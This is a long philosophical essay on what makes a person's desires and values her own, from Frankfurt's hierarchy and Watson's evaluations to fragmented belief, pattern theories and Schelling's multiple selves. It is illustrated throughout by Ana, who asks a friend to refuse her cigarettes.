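David Velleman thought the causal theory left out something bigger. In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), he imagined a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's offhand comments provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Later the man realises that, in the weeks before the meeting, his grievances had hardened into a decision to end the friendship, and that this decision had made his remarks sharper. His desires caused the decision and the decision caused his words in roughly the usual way, so the causal chain wasn't deviant. Yet he may feel that he neither made the decision nor carried it out, and that his resentment was speaking instead of him.

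Both accounts of speech in the previous section imply that the man said those things and may owe his friend an apology. Velleman asked a different question, whether the man took part in ending the friendship. The causal theory describes mental events inside a person and their effects, but Velleman complained that it doesn't describe a person doing anything. He thought that at best it captures defective actions like the man's.

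He didn't want to fix this by supposing that people have an unexplained power to start causal chains from nothing, so he had to find an ordinary mental state that could play the agent's role. Other philosophers had already proposed candidates while asking what makes somebody free or what makes somebody a person.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

Harry Frankfurt proposed the most influential candidate in a 1971 essay that Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. Frankfurt used "will" for the desire that actually moves a person to act, and "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be one's will. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients, without wanting to take it. He has a second-order desire but not a second-order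 volition, because he doesn't want the craving to move him to act.

Frankfurt then described three addicts with the same irresistible craving:

- The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants his desire to abstain to be the one that moves him.
- The wanton addict may also have some desire to abstain, and may plan cleverly how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire wins.
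- The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

The unwilling addict identifies with his desire to abstain, and withdraws from his craving, by forming a second-order volition. He can therefore intelligibly say that the force moving him is not his own, even though the craving is literally one of his desires. The willing addict makes his craving his own in the same way, and Frankfurt thought he might be morally responsible for taking the drug even though he would have taken it anyway.

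Ana clearly has a second-order volition at noon, since she has recruited a friend to help ensure that her wish to stop prevails over her craving. Her position at eleven is less clear, because "Give me one" is consistent with three possibilities. She may still hope to hold out, in which case she resembles the unwilling addict, though nothing suggests that her craving is irresistible. She may have stopped caring for the evening which desire wins, in which case she is acting wantonly. Or she may have thought "to hell with it" and wanted the craving to win, in which case, on Frankfurt's view, the craving is as much her own at eleven as the wish to stop was at noon.

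It is unclear why a second-order desire should have more authority than a first-order one. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked whether someone could also be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails. Since they are only desires, adding them to a conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders". A third-order desire won't help, because the same question arises about it. If a higher desire has authority only when the person identifies with it through a still higher one, the series never ends. If it has authority without that, it is hard to see why the lower desire needed endorsement.

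Frankfurt anticipated the regress and answered that it ends when a person identifies "decisively" with a first-order desire. If someone wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work, no further question remains about whether he wants to want this. Watson replied that in that case the commitment makes the desire the person's own and the hierarchy is unnecessary, since people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. He also thought Frankfurt had misdescribed how people deliberate. They usually begin by asking what is most worth doing, as Ana presumably did when she thought about her lungs before her cravings, and only later, if at all, ask which of their desires they would like to be moved by.

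### Watson and the cool moment

Watson's own proposal was that people's evaluations speak for them. He explained it with the usual model of rational choice, which scores each action $a$ by its expected desirability:

$$D(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,V(s)$$

Here $s$ ranges over the possible outcomes, $P(s\mid a)$ is the probability of an outcome if the person does $a$, and $V(s)$ is the value of that outcome to the person. On a view that Watson associates with David Hume, reason supplies the probabilities and does the sum, while the values come from whatever the person happens to desire. On the view he takes from Plato, reason also supplies the values, by judging what is good. Those judgements can move people to act, but so can appetites and passions, which contribute nothing to $V$. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, yet he gives that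 outcome no value at all, not even a small positive value that other considerations outweigh.

Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system, which produces judgements about what is best to do, all things considered, from the motivational system, which comprises whatever moves the person to act. People act unfreely when they are moved to do something other than what they judge best. Someone's values are, roughly, the principles and ends that she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

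On Watson's account, a person's values can include satisfying an appetite and can leave out a feeling of guilt. A person may feel guilty about divorce only because of her upbringing, while seeing nothing wrong with it, and Watson doesn't count the guilt as one of her values. Most people value eating partly because they enjoy it when they are hungry, and would think it a loss if capsules replaced dinner. So Ana could value an occasional cigarette, if she would say in a cool moment that life without one would be poorer.

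Ana's remark at noon is good evidence of her values on this account, because she seems to have made it in a cool moment. Watson also points out that some desires affect a person's evaluations only while the desires last. If Ana sincerely says at eleven that a cigarette is worth it, but thought otherwise that afternoon and thinks otherwise again the next morning, the craving probably influenced her judgement. Watson concedes that this makes a person's values hard to identify, and Ana's friend can't wait until morning to see whether she changes her mind.

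Velleman objected that people can feel estranged from their values too. A woman who grew up in a strict household may judge, at her calmest, that idleness is wicked, but regard this judgement as her father's and wish she were free of it. Watson had argued that nobody can disown all her values at once, because she needs some of them to judge the others by. That seems right, but the woman disowns only one. In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson also conceded that indoctrination can shape evaluations just as it can shape second-order volitions. The conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might act in line with both. He later gave up the account, partly because people can embrace a course of action without judging it best, as Sam seems to with his wine. The account also implies, uncomfortably, that Huckleberry Finn's protecting Jim did not speak for him, because his considered judgement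 was that he should turn Jim in.

### Wholeheartedness, and a desire nobody can disown

In his later work, Frankfurt tried to stop the regress without adding another attitude that would itself need endorsing. He held that a higher-order desire speaks for a person if the person is satisfied with it. Satisfaction here is only the absence, in the mind as a whole, of any tendency to change, not a judgement or a feeling of approval. Ana could crave cigarettes all day and still be wholehearted at noon about wanting to stop, as long as she had no inclination to reconsider.

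Michael Bratman pointed out that people may have no inclination to change because they are exhausted or depressed. By eleven, Ana might have drifted into wanting the craving to win because she was too tired to mind. She would seem to pass Frankfurt's test, but few of us would call that wholehearted. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, adds a worry, which he traces to the Romantics, that someone whose attitudes never conflict may be unable to mature. And if the absence of resistance gives an attitude its authority, an unopposed first-order desire ought to have it too, which makes it unclear what the hierarchy is still for. Frankfurt eventually moved some way in this direction, writing in 2006 that people identify with the contents of their own minds by default.

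Velleman looked for a motive that nobody could disown. When a person reviews her motives, some motive must be driving the review, and she can't step back from that one at the same time. Velleman thought it was the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Anyone who tried to reject this desire for a good reason would be acting on it. He supposed that the desire adds its force to whichever motives seem to provide the strongest reasons, and that we describe this as the agent taking sides. In the quarrel, the man's resentment produced the sharp words without that added force.

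By this test, Ana took part fully at noon, when she thought about her reasons for stopping and acted on them. She took part fully at eleven only if she regarded the pleasure or relief of smoking as reason enough to smoke. If she smoked from craving without regarding it that way, she did not act in the full sense.

Few have accepted the proposal. Alfred Mele objects, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, that agents deliberate, decide and act, and a desire does none of these things. He would say that a person estranged from her motive still takes part in what she does, but defectively. The proposal also has an internal difficulty. Perhaps nobody could lose the desire to act for *some* reason and still be an agent. But Ana has some reason to smoke and some reason to refuse, so this desire can't determine which she does. A desire to act for the *best* reasons could, but people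 can lose that desire on a bad evening and still act.

### Bratman's policies

Bratman agreed that the causal theory was incomplete, but he thought the missing attitude only had to be one that the person doesn't in fact disown, not one that nobody could disown. He built his account from plans, which stay in force until the planner has a special reason to reconsider them. A policy is an open-ended plan for a certain kind of situation, and a self-governing policy is about which of one's desires to treat as reasons and how much weight to give them. Millgram illustrates the idea with a hiring committee that decides to give an applicant's field a lot of weight, to use affirmative action as a tie-breaker and to ignore rank. Ana might likewise have a policy of giving her cravings no weight.

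Bratman explains the authority of such policies using a broadly Lockean view of personal identity. On this view, psychological connections, such as remembering what one did and carrying out what one planned, make someone the same person over the years. Policies about reasons organise many of these connections, so they help to make up the person who persists, and Bratman infers that they can speak for her. He adds that she must be satisfied with the policy, meaning that it doesn't conflict with her other self-governing policies.

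What this implies about Ana depends more on the preceding months than on the two times of day. If she has long refused to count a craving as a reason, she was applying her policy at noon and acted against it at eleven. If she first thought of stopping ten minutes before noon, she had at most a plan for one evening. This helps the friend more than anything about orders of desire, because the friend may well have known Ana for months.

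The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that policies hold a person together to the claim that they speak for her. Millgram points out that a cover holds a book together without expressing its contents, and that police may hold a state together without being its spokesmen. He also describes a daydream in which he is rich and has a policy of giving generously to any institution that lets him attach an embarrassing title to the gift, such as the Foolish Professorship of Philosophy. He might elaborate this policy for years, have no wish to change it, and even follow it if the money ever arrived, but it would still be a fantasy. The alienation objection applies here too, since a man may have deferred to his older brother as a matter of policy for thirty years and hate doing so, without ever having formed a rival policy.

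Other critics think a policy needs a judgement behind it. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a collection of essays on Bratman describes an argument by Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Michael Smith. They imagine somebody who has all the right commitments to a desire but believes that the desire wouldn't survive rational scrutiny, and they argue that she doesn't really value what she desires. The reviewer answers that Bratman is mainly interested in choices that reasons don't settle, such as whether to devote one's life to public service or to one's family. A person can commit herself to one of these without thinking it better than the other. So the argument seems to show that people can't fully identify with what they judge to be bad, but not that they must judge something best before they can identify with it. If Ana thinks at eleven that smoking is stupid, adopting a policy in favour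 of it wouldn't make it one of her values.

### Hornsby's objection to the search

Hornsby thinks the search rests on a mistake. The standard theory breaks an action up into states and events, and Velleman then asks where the agent is. But an action is a person's doing something, so finding an action normally means finding an agent too. Hornsby imagines Jane, who receives a complete account of the nerve impulses involved in raising an arm, with no mention of the creature they occur in. Jane could not find somebody raising his arm anywhere in this account. Adding another state, such as Velleman's special desire, wouldn't help her. A desire is also too small to be the agent, who is a whole human being.

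On this view, the resentment in Velleman's story belongs to the man and the craving belongs to Ana, whether or not they approve of these motives. Hornsby contrasts such motives with anarchic hand syndrome, in which a brain injury causes a person's hand to move against her will. Hornsby agrees that people can feel more or less alienated from what they do, but she thinks alienated people fall short of an ideal that includes self-control and self-understanding, rather than lacking a particular mental ingredient. Most actions fall far short of this ideal. A woman who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys an evening paper on the way to the bus isn't expressing her deepest values, but there is nothing wrong with her agency.

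So Ana asked both times, at noon and at eleven, though perhaps with less self-control the second time. This seems right about who acted, but it helps less with what she values, because both motives can be hers even if she values only what one of them aims at. Hornsby's ideal agent has values and acts on her judgements about them, but Hornsby doesn't say what makes a value the agent's own.

### Millgram's professor

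Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman all treat a divided agent as in some way defective. Millgram disagrees. He argues that people specialise intensely in a profession or a social role, and then often have to leave it and specialise in something else. Policies work well inside a stable role but are much less useful for leaving one, because nobody can make a policy for unforeseeable circumstances.

His example is a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. The professor's policies are to take his old supervisor's advice, to ignore outlandish rumours when making important choices, and to keep politics out of career decisions. These served him well for years. Now he has lost his post, the rumours concern what happens to people after their arrest, and his supervisor tells him that things are bound to improve. If he abandons all these policies and flees, we would say that he was thinking for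 himself for once. Yet none of his policies supported the decision, so Bratman's account doesn't explain what makes it his own.

Bratman has never claimed to describe the only possible kind of self-government, so the example reveals a gap in his account rather than a contradiction. He replies that a break like this must be guided by some very general, plan-like commitment if it is to count as self-government. Millgram suggests that people can instead take guidance from signals such as frustration and boredom. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that not every inexplicable reaction to one's surroundings can count as self-government, and proposes that the professor could be guided by his judgement that he has been getting things wrong. That would support something like Watson's view. In any case, the example is good evidence that a decision can be a person's own without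 any long-standing attitude behind it.

Millgram's segments usually last for years, so Ana at noon and Ana at eleven probably belong to the same one. His argument matters more for giving up smoking altogether. If Ana has smoked since school and has built her breaks, friendships and evenings around it, most of her settled policies may well favour smoking. What she said at noon could be the start of a break with them. In that case, she could still be speaking fully for herself, even though what she said has no history behind it, which Bratman would count against it.

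Millgram also asks what the distinction between "really mine" and "merely mine" is for. Philosophers usually connect it with responsibility, since others sometimes accept the excuse that it was the drink talking. But an excuse can work this way only if other people can check it, and nobody else can inspect the upper levels of a private hierarchy of attitudes. Ana's friend can see how Ana talks about smoking, what she does about it from month to month, and how she feels on the mornings after, but can't see her second-order volitions or tell whether she is satisfied with them.

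## Values as a pattern in everything the person does

Perhaps the friend doesn't need to see any further into Ana than that. On the pattern theories, no attitude inside her has the special role of representing what she values. Her saying "I want to stop smoking" is one piece of her conduct, and an interpreter has to make sense of it along with the rest.

### Interpreting a person from scratch

The view grew out of a puzzle about language. In an example from David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974), people shout "Ionlay!" We could guess what the word meant if we knew they thought a lion was present, or tell what they thought if we knew what the word meant, but at the start we know neither. Donald Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter has to work out a speaker's words and beliefs together. Davidson's interpreter starts from a principle of charity,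 assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent, mostly right and mostly in favour of good things, by the interpreter's own standards. Without some such assumption, the interpreter could read almost any meaning into a sentence by crediting the speaker with a strange enough belief.

Lewis enlarged the problem. Suppose we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, down to the last particle, including how he would have moved if things had gone differently. What makes it true that he believes, desires and means what he does? Lewis wasn't looking for a practical method of finding out. He wanted to know how the physical facts settle the other facts, and he proposed six principles, which he took to be platitudes about people:

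- **Charity:** Karl believes and desires what he ought to, or what we would have believed and desired in his place.
- **Rationalization:** his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does.
- **Truthfulness:** he and the people he talks to try to utter sentences only when they are true, and expect this of each other.
- **Generativity:** a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
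- **Manifestation:** the sentences he is disposed to utter normally express what he believes.
- **Triangle:** his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Rationalization does most of the work where values are concerned. It takes the expected desirability $D$ from Watson's model of rational choice and uses it in reverse. If $b^*$ is what Karl actually does at some moment, then for anything else $b$ that he could have done, his beliefs and desires must give

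$$D(b^*)\;\ge\;D(b)$$

Lewis starts with what Karl does and asks which beliefs and desires would have made it his best option.

On its own, the principle is too easy to satisfy. Lewis lets desires change over time, so an interpreter could say that Ana cared about her lungs at noon and only about nicotine at eleven that night. Charity limits this by requiring, in Lewis's more careful version, that a single system of basic values yield roughly our desires, given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires, given his. The match need only be rough because upbringing can change what people like for its own sake, and Karl may have learned to enjoy raw eel. An interpreter who gives Ana a completely new set of basic values every evening meets this standard poorly.

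Lewis also considered a method, based on Davidson's work, that starts by inferring a person's beliefs from what they are disposed to say. He thought it gave language too much weight. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour, including his speech, before asking what his words mean. At that first stage, Ana's remark at noon counts as a string of sounds, and its explanation has to fit with the explanation of her smoking at eleven.

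### Prediction, and a precise order for lunch

Daniel Dennett reached a similar position by asking how people predict what things will do. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes three strategies they use. A cook who knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner takes the physical stance. Someone who expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, takes the design stance. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

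Suppose we overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. Someone she calls "dear" is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks them to bring a bottle of wine. We can predict that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics could predict this too, but would have to calculate what happened at every junction on the way. Dennett thinks the Martian would miss a real pattern. He holds that a person believes something if the most predictive interpretation of them includes that belief, and that there is nothing more to believing it.

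For Dennett, a person's statement of what she wants is unusually good evidence of the desire, and it can also change the desire. Nobody could guess that a diner wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy unless the diner said so. But putting a desire into words can make it more exact. If a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many, the waiter is asking for more precision than the customer's hunger had. A person who takes pride in keeping her word also gains a reason to get exactly what she said she wanted. When Ana tells a friend that she wants to stop smoking, she may be turning a dislike of her cough and some worry about money into a more definite desire. Having told her friend, she also has a new reason to make the statement true.

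Some people don't fit any interpretation well. When somebody seems to hold contradictory beliefs or to be deceiving himself, Dennett says there is no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires he has, though it is an objective fact that the strategy has broken down. Lewis mentions the "confused desires of a compulsive thief", for whom every interpretation violates some principle and several compromises may be equally good. If Ana is like the thief, the question "Does she really want to stop?" may have no answer. It may still be possible to say something more definite about a person whose conduct is inconsistent.

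### Lewis's map of Princeton

Lewis used himself as an example in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, but Lewis didn't believe everything, nor did he believe the three claims joined into a single sentence.

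Lewis explained this by saying that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments. A fragment is a body of information that guides a person for some purposes or in some situations but not in others. One of his fragments contained the direction of the street, another the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. He counted himself as believing a claim if at least one fragment contained or implied it, and no fragment implied all three claims together. As soon as he put the fragments together, he changed his beliefs and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

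In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines how Lewis would act on these beliefs. When somebody on Nassau Street asks him which way is north, he points across the street. On the train, he points along the track. To get from one to the other, he sets off at right angles to the one he is on. No single consistent map explains all of this. A theorist who insists on one map has to say that some of Lewis's behaviour isn't guided by his beliefs, even though he points just as deliberately in both places.

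Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, propose listing which information is available to a person for which purposes. Their first example is Jack, whose neighbour is Beatrice Ogden. He answers at once that she lives in 23-H when you ask how he knows her, but he struggles when you ask who lives in 23-H. He has the information but can't retrieve it from the address, much as you can't easily look up a name in a telephone book when you only have the number.

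Elga and Rayo call such a list an access table, and it can distinguish people whom vaguer descriptions run together. One witness to a crime picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps the police artist to draw a fat, beardless one. A second witness picks beardless men and helps to draw bearded ones. Both are "confused about the beard", but they will do different things, and their tables say which. With a few details added to her story, Ana's table might look like this:

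| What Ana is doing | Information available to her for it |
|---|---|
| Telling her friend at noon what she wants | One cigarette usually leads to a packet; smoking makes her cough |
| Deciding at eleven whether to ask for a cigarette | A cigarette would calm her within minutes; she asked her friend at noon to refuse |
| Answering a text at eleven from a colleague who has also given up and wants "just one" | One cigarette usually leads to a packet |
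| Filling in an insurance form | She is a smoker |

If we had only the first two rows, we could say that Ana's beliefs changed between noon and eleven. Egan points out that conflicts at a single time are a clearer problem for the idea of one unified set of beliefs, and the text message shows such a conflict. If Ana can warn her colleague at eleven, she still has the information but isn't applying it to herself.

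An access table lists information, and we can use it to predict what somebody will do only if we add her desires. Ana's values could therefore stay the same all day while her behaviour changes. Her friend could test this explanation by saying, "You've just told your colleague that it's never only one." If the trouble is missing information, this reminder should at least make Ana hesitate. If she agrees and holds out her hand anyway, the conflict is in what she wants, which a table of information doesn't represent. She would then also be akratic in Davidson's sense, whereas Ana as the table describes her might not be, since at eleven she may not judge that refusing would be better.

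### Whether fragments explain anything

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments only redescribes the inconsistency. Suppose we say that Ana acts on her belief about packets whenever the fragment containing it is active. The only meaning Norby finds for "active" is that the person is disposed to act on the beliefs in the fragment, so we have only said that Ana acts on the belief when she acts on it. We could discover the circumstances in which she does, but then we would predict her actions from those circumstances, and the fragment would add nothing.

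A weaker claim is that somebody who believes a thing will act on it in at least some circumstances. Norby replies that people who don't believe it do this too. You tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know the tooth isn't gold, but I talk as if it were, to keep the conversation moving. Likewise, if Ana had only wanted to avoid an argument when she told her friend at noon that one cigarette leads to a packet, she would have acted just as the first row of her table predicts.

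Elga and Rayo accept that a table with a separate row for every occasion would be just a list. They want rows broad enough to describe a person systematically, but narrow enough to capture as many of her dispositions as possible. They leave open what mechanism produces the pattern, as decision theorists usually do with degrees of belief. On their view, a person believes something when her table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily expect from a believer, so its appearing in one row isn't enough. This seems to deal with the case of the gold tooth, because I would stop treating it as gold as soon as the conversation ended. But the account still treats a fragment as a way of describing Ana, and doesn't explain why she reaches for the packet.

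Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, make the bolder claim that fragments are separate stores in memory. On their account, people normally update one store at a time. A contradiction within a store triggers a repair, but a contradiction between stores may last for years. Several stores may also hold copies of the same belief. They predict that people will hold many inconsistent beliefs, and that irrelevant changes of setting will affect which ones they use.

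Some of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's best evidence comes from an experiment that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994. Participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that the room where the fire started contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and the next told some participants that it didn't. Over 90 per cent of that group later recalled the correction. Yet 90 per cent of those who had seen a correction still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained the fire, for instance by blaming the toxic fumes on "burning paint". Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that people stored the report and the correction separately, and retrieved only the report when asked about causes. They also cite conditioning studies, in which a dog that learns in one room that a bell means food, and unlearns it in another, salivates at the bell again when it returns to the first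 room.

Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, agree that people hold inconsistent beliefs but doubt that fragments are needed to explain them. They asked 500 people sets of three related questions, such as whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. In that order, 20.5 per cent of participants gave inconsistent answers. In the reverse order, which brought the relevant knowledge to mind first, 8 per cent did. In a second experiment with a much stricter test, 8 per cent of participants contradicted themselves, chose to revise and blamed their own answers rather than the wording.

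Sommer and Lombrozo point out that all three questions about whales concern the same topic, so a theory that sorts fragments by topic would presumably put the answers in the same fragment. If each answer had its own fragment, fragments would explain nothing. They think we should expect inconsistency anyway, because nobody could check every belief against every other. People notice a contradiction when both beliefs come to mind at once.

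So there is good evidence that people can't always use what they know, but much weaker evidence that they keep it in separate stores. Bendaña and Mandelbaum themselves say they have no idea how to tell one badly searched store from several separate ones. Ana's friend doesn't need to settle this, because on either theory the practical advice is to help Ana recall at eleven what she knows at noon.

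### Juliet's opinions

Eric Schwitzgebel's work on people who don't live by their sincere opinions extends the idea of fragmentation from beliefs toward values. He describes Juliet, who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that the races are equally intelligent. Yet when she helps to hire an office manager, no black applicant ever seems to her the brightest, even if one is. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel calls this a case of in-between belief, where it isn't quite right to say either that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't.

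*The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2021) contrasts two ways to use the word "believe". For an intellectualist, Juliet's sincere endorsement of equality is enough, or nearly enough, for her to believe in it. For a pragmatist, she must also "walk the walk". Schwitzgebel prefers the second use because it directs attention to what matters most about belief. His argument is about which concept is more useful, so an intellectualist could still say that Juliet believes in equality and has terrible habits. But the pragmatist's usage is more natural for values. A man who says that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid, and is rude to every cleaner he meets, doesn't fully value what he says he values. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have studied how well professors of ethics live up to their own stated views.

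On this approach, Ana partly values stopping. How much she values it depends not just on one cigarette but also on things like whether she still buys packets, whether she avoids the bar, and whether she is annoyed or relieved when her friend refuses her. A yes-or-no answer would leave out most of this.

### Huckleberry Finn's better half

Unlike Juliet, whose conduct is worse than her principles, Huckleberry Finn acts better than his. Huck sets off in a canoe to report Jim and meets two armed men hunting for runaways. They ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck says the man is white and lets them suppose that there is smallpox on board. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong, and he never concludes that slavery is unjust.

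The philosopher Jonathan Bennett took Huck to be a boy whose sympathy overcomes his bad morality, but Nomy Arpaly gives him more credit. During their weeks on the river, Huck has talked with Jim about hopes and fears and has come to see him as a person much like himself, though he never puts this into words. Arpaly thinks this perception stops Huck from handing Jim over, which means he is responding to what makes doing so wrong. A squeamish boy who protected Jim only because he hated scenes would have acted for a worse reason.

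Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder developed the example into a "whole-self" account in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999). They ask how well the motives behind an act fit with the rest of the person's deep beliefs and desires, whereas Frankfurt and Watson looked for a privileged part of the person. Huck's loyalty to Jim shows in much of what he notices, feels and does, so he deserves more praise for acting on it than he would for acting on a stray impulse, even though doing so violates his official principles.

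The account doesn't automatically favour deeds over words. If Ana's wish to stop smoking is connected with her hopes for her health, her embarrassment about her cough and her trust in her friend, while the craving is connected with little else, the wish is more deeply hers even if she gives in to the craving on most nights. But if smoking is how she relaxes, makes friends and gets through the working day, the craving is deeply connected too.

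### When the pattern has more than one reading

The main difficulty for all these views is that the same conduct can support several interpretations. Charlie Steiner, in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), notes that one can take several intentional-stance views of the same human, depending on the observer, the surroundings and what the observer hopes to gain. Charity makes this worse, because interpreters start from their own values. Huck's neighbours would think that he ought to want Jim returned, and might treat what he did in the canoe as a lapse. Lewis anticipated this objection and asked, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" Dennett's reply is more helpful in this case, because the neighbours' interpretation wrongly predicts that Huck will give Jim up when the armed men ask.

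Prediction doesn't always settle which interpretation is right. Suppose one friend thinks that Ana wants to stop smoking but weakens when she is tired, and another thinks that she enjoys both smoking and being someone who is about to stop. Both interpretations may fit the past year equally well, but they differ on what Ana would do if a doctor offered her a pill that removed the craving for good. On the second interpretation, she would find reasons not to take it. Lewis counts what people would do among the physical facts, so her response to such an offer can help decide between the interpretations even if nobody ever makes it.

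Yet Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have since proved that even a complete account of what somebody would do in every situation doesn't determine her goals unless we assume something about how she turns goals into actions. Lewis would presumably say that his principles are the assumptions we need. He was confident that they would never permit two perfect but different interpretations of one person, and if somebody proved that they did, he would conclude that we had overlooked a principle. He called this a credo, and it is hard to see it as more than that.

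Another objection is that the pattern view doesn't allow a person to act against a value she truly holds. If Ana's values are whatever fits her conduct, and she smokes every night, how can she truthfully say that she wants to stop? Part of the answer is that her conduct also includes asking her friend to refuse her. She may also hide her lighter, pay for a course and feel miserable each morning, and the theory that she simply likes smoking explains none of this.

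In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis says he was wrong to interpret Karl in isolation, and compares him to a mass-produced calculator. A certain hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what that state normally does in calculators of that model. A defective calculator can be in that state, and so have the number in its register, even if the state doesn't have its usual effects there. Similarly, Ana might be in the state that leads most people to give something up, and so really want to stop, even though it never has that effect on her. But Lewis insists that such failures be exceptional, so a state that hardly ever led anybody to give anything up couldn't be a desire to stop.

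The replies are less convincing for somebody who has only just changed her mind. When the evidence first persuades Juliet, she hasn't yet had time to change the habits of a lifetime. Pattern theorists can point to what she would now do if someone challenged her, but most of her conduct still counts against her. They have to say she has at most begun to value equality, which seems ungenerous if, like Millgram's professor, she is thinking for herself for the first time.

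## The person as a group of agents

Multi-agent theories treat Ana as a group of agents, rather than assuming that one set of values lies behind everything she does. On this view, "I want to stop smoking" could be one side of a bargain, the result of something like a vote, or a move by one agent against another, so it may not report what Ana as a whole values.

### Schelling's two smokers

The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, noticed that people use the same tactics on themselves as on their opponents. *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (Schelling, 1978) mentions smokers who carry no cigarettes, so they have to beg for each one. Schelling thought each of these smokers behaved like two people, one who wants healthy lungs and one who loves tobacco. The first may be in charge nearly all day, but the second needs only a few minutes to ruin the plan.

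Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, distinguished this conflict from ordinary changes of mood. Suppose two travellers both expect to want to watch the late film in their hotel rooms. One asks for a room with a television, and the other for a room without one. The first plans to satisfy her later desire, as if an impartial referee inside her were dividing the evening among her moods. The second plans to thwart it, and Schelling thinks that no such referee exists in cases like this. Different selves take turns in command, and each cares what happens during the other's turn.

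At noon Ana is like the second traveller. Asking a friend to refuse her is a standard tactic. Schelling's *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* lists it alongside ordering lunch in advance and throwing your car keys into the dark. Schelling concluded that people in this position are more like a small group than like the consumer in an economics textbook. The selves are rarely present at the same time and can't easily negotiate, so they play a strategic game against each other.

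Ana's friend then has to decide which of Ana's selves to side with. Schelling observed that when someone who is trying to quit smoking begs us for a cigarette, we may give them one, but we feel guilty. We usually feel obligated to the earlier self, who asked for our help and will want an explanation tomorrow.

Schelling came to distrust this feeling. In an old film of *Moby-Dick*, three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg, though he begs them not to. At first Schelling thought this was an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he noticed that he would be thanking them only once the burning had stopped. He decided that he couldn't weigh an hour of agony against the rest of a life, just as many economists think we can't measure one person's pleasure against another's, so in favouring the Ahab who wanted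 to live he was only taking sides. He also pointed out that he wrote about getting up in the morning only when he was awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed had no say in what he wrote. Ana's noon self has a similar advantage, because people tend to discuss their smoking when they aren't desperate for a cigarette.

The noon self can't rely much on the law. In Schelling's account, a legally binding promise must be made to someone, and a person who makes a promise to herself can release herself whenever she likes. A clinic can't hold a client who agreed to be locked in but now wants to leave. Ana's friend has promised to refuse her, but the promise was made to Ana, so she seems able to waive it at eleven. Schelling asked whether a friend may keep such a promise anyway, but gave no general answer. The same question arises with advance directives in medicine.

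### The arithmetic of noon and eleven

Economists have a simple model of such reversals, which doesn't require the two selves to like different things. A person counts immediate payoffs in full and multiplies all later ones by a factor β, which is less than one for anybody who favours the present:

$$\text{value now}=\text{immediate payoff}+\beta\times\text{later payoffs}$$

*Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) calls β the present-bias factor and cites a 1997 paper by the economist David Laibson on the tendency β measures. Suppose Ana's β is 0.5, and a cigarette gives her 6 units of pleasure tonight but takes away 10 units of health and money later.

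| When Ana does the sum | Pleasure | Cost | Balance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | −2 | refuse |
| Eleven | 6 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | +1 | smoke |

The cigarette is as pleasant and as harmful at noon as it is at eleven. Ana's choice changes only because the pleasure is now immediate, while the harm is still in the future.

If Ana foresees this at noon, she will realise that resolving not to smoke isn't enough, because at eleven she will redo the sum and get a different answer. She has to change what goes into the sum. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes such a person's choices as a game between her selves at different times, in which each self makes its best move given what it expects the later selves to do. Ana's best move at noon is to recruit her friend. If the friend refuses, she can't get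 the 6 units.

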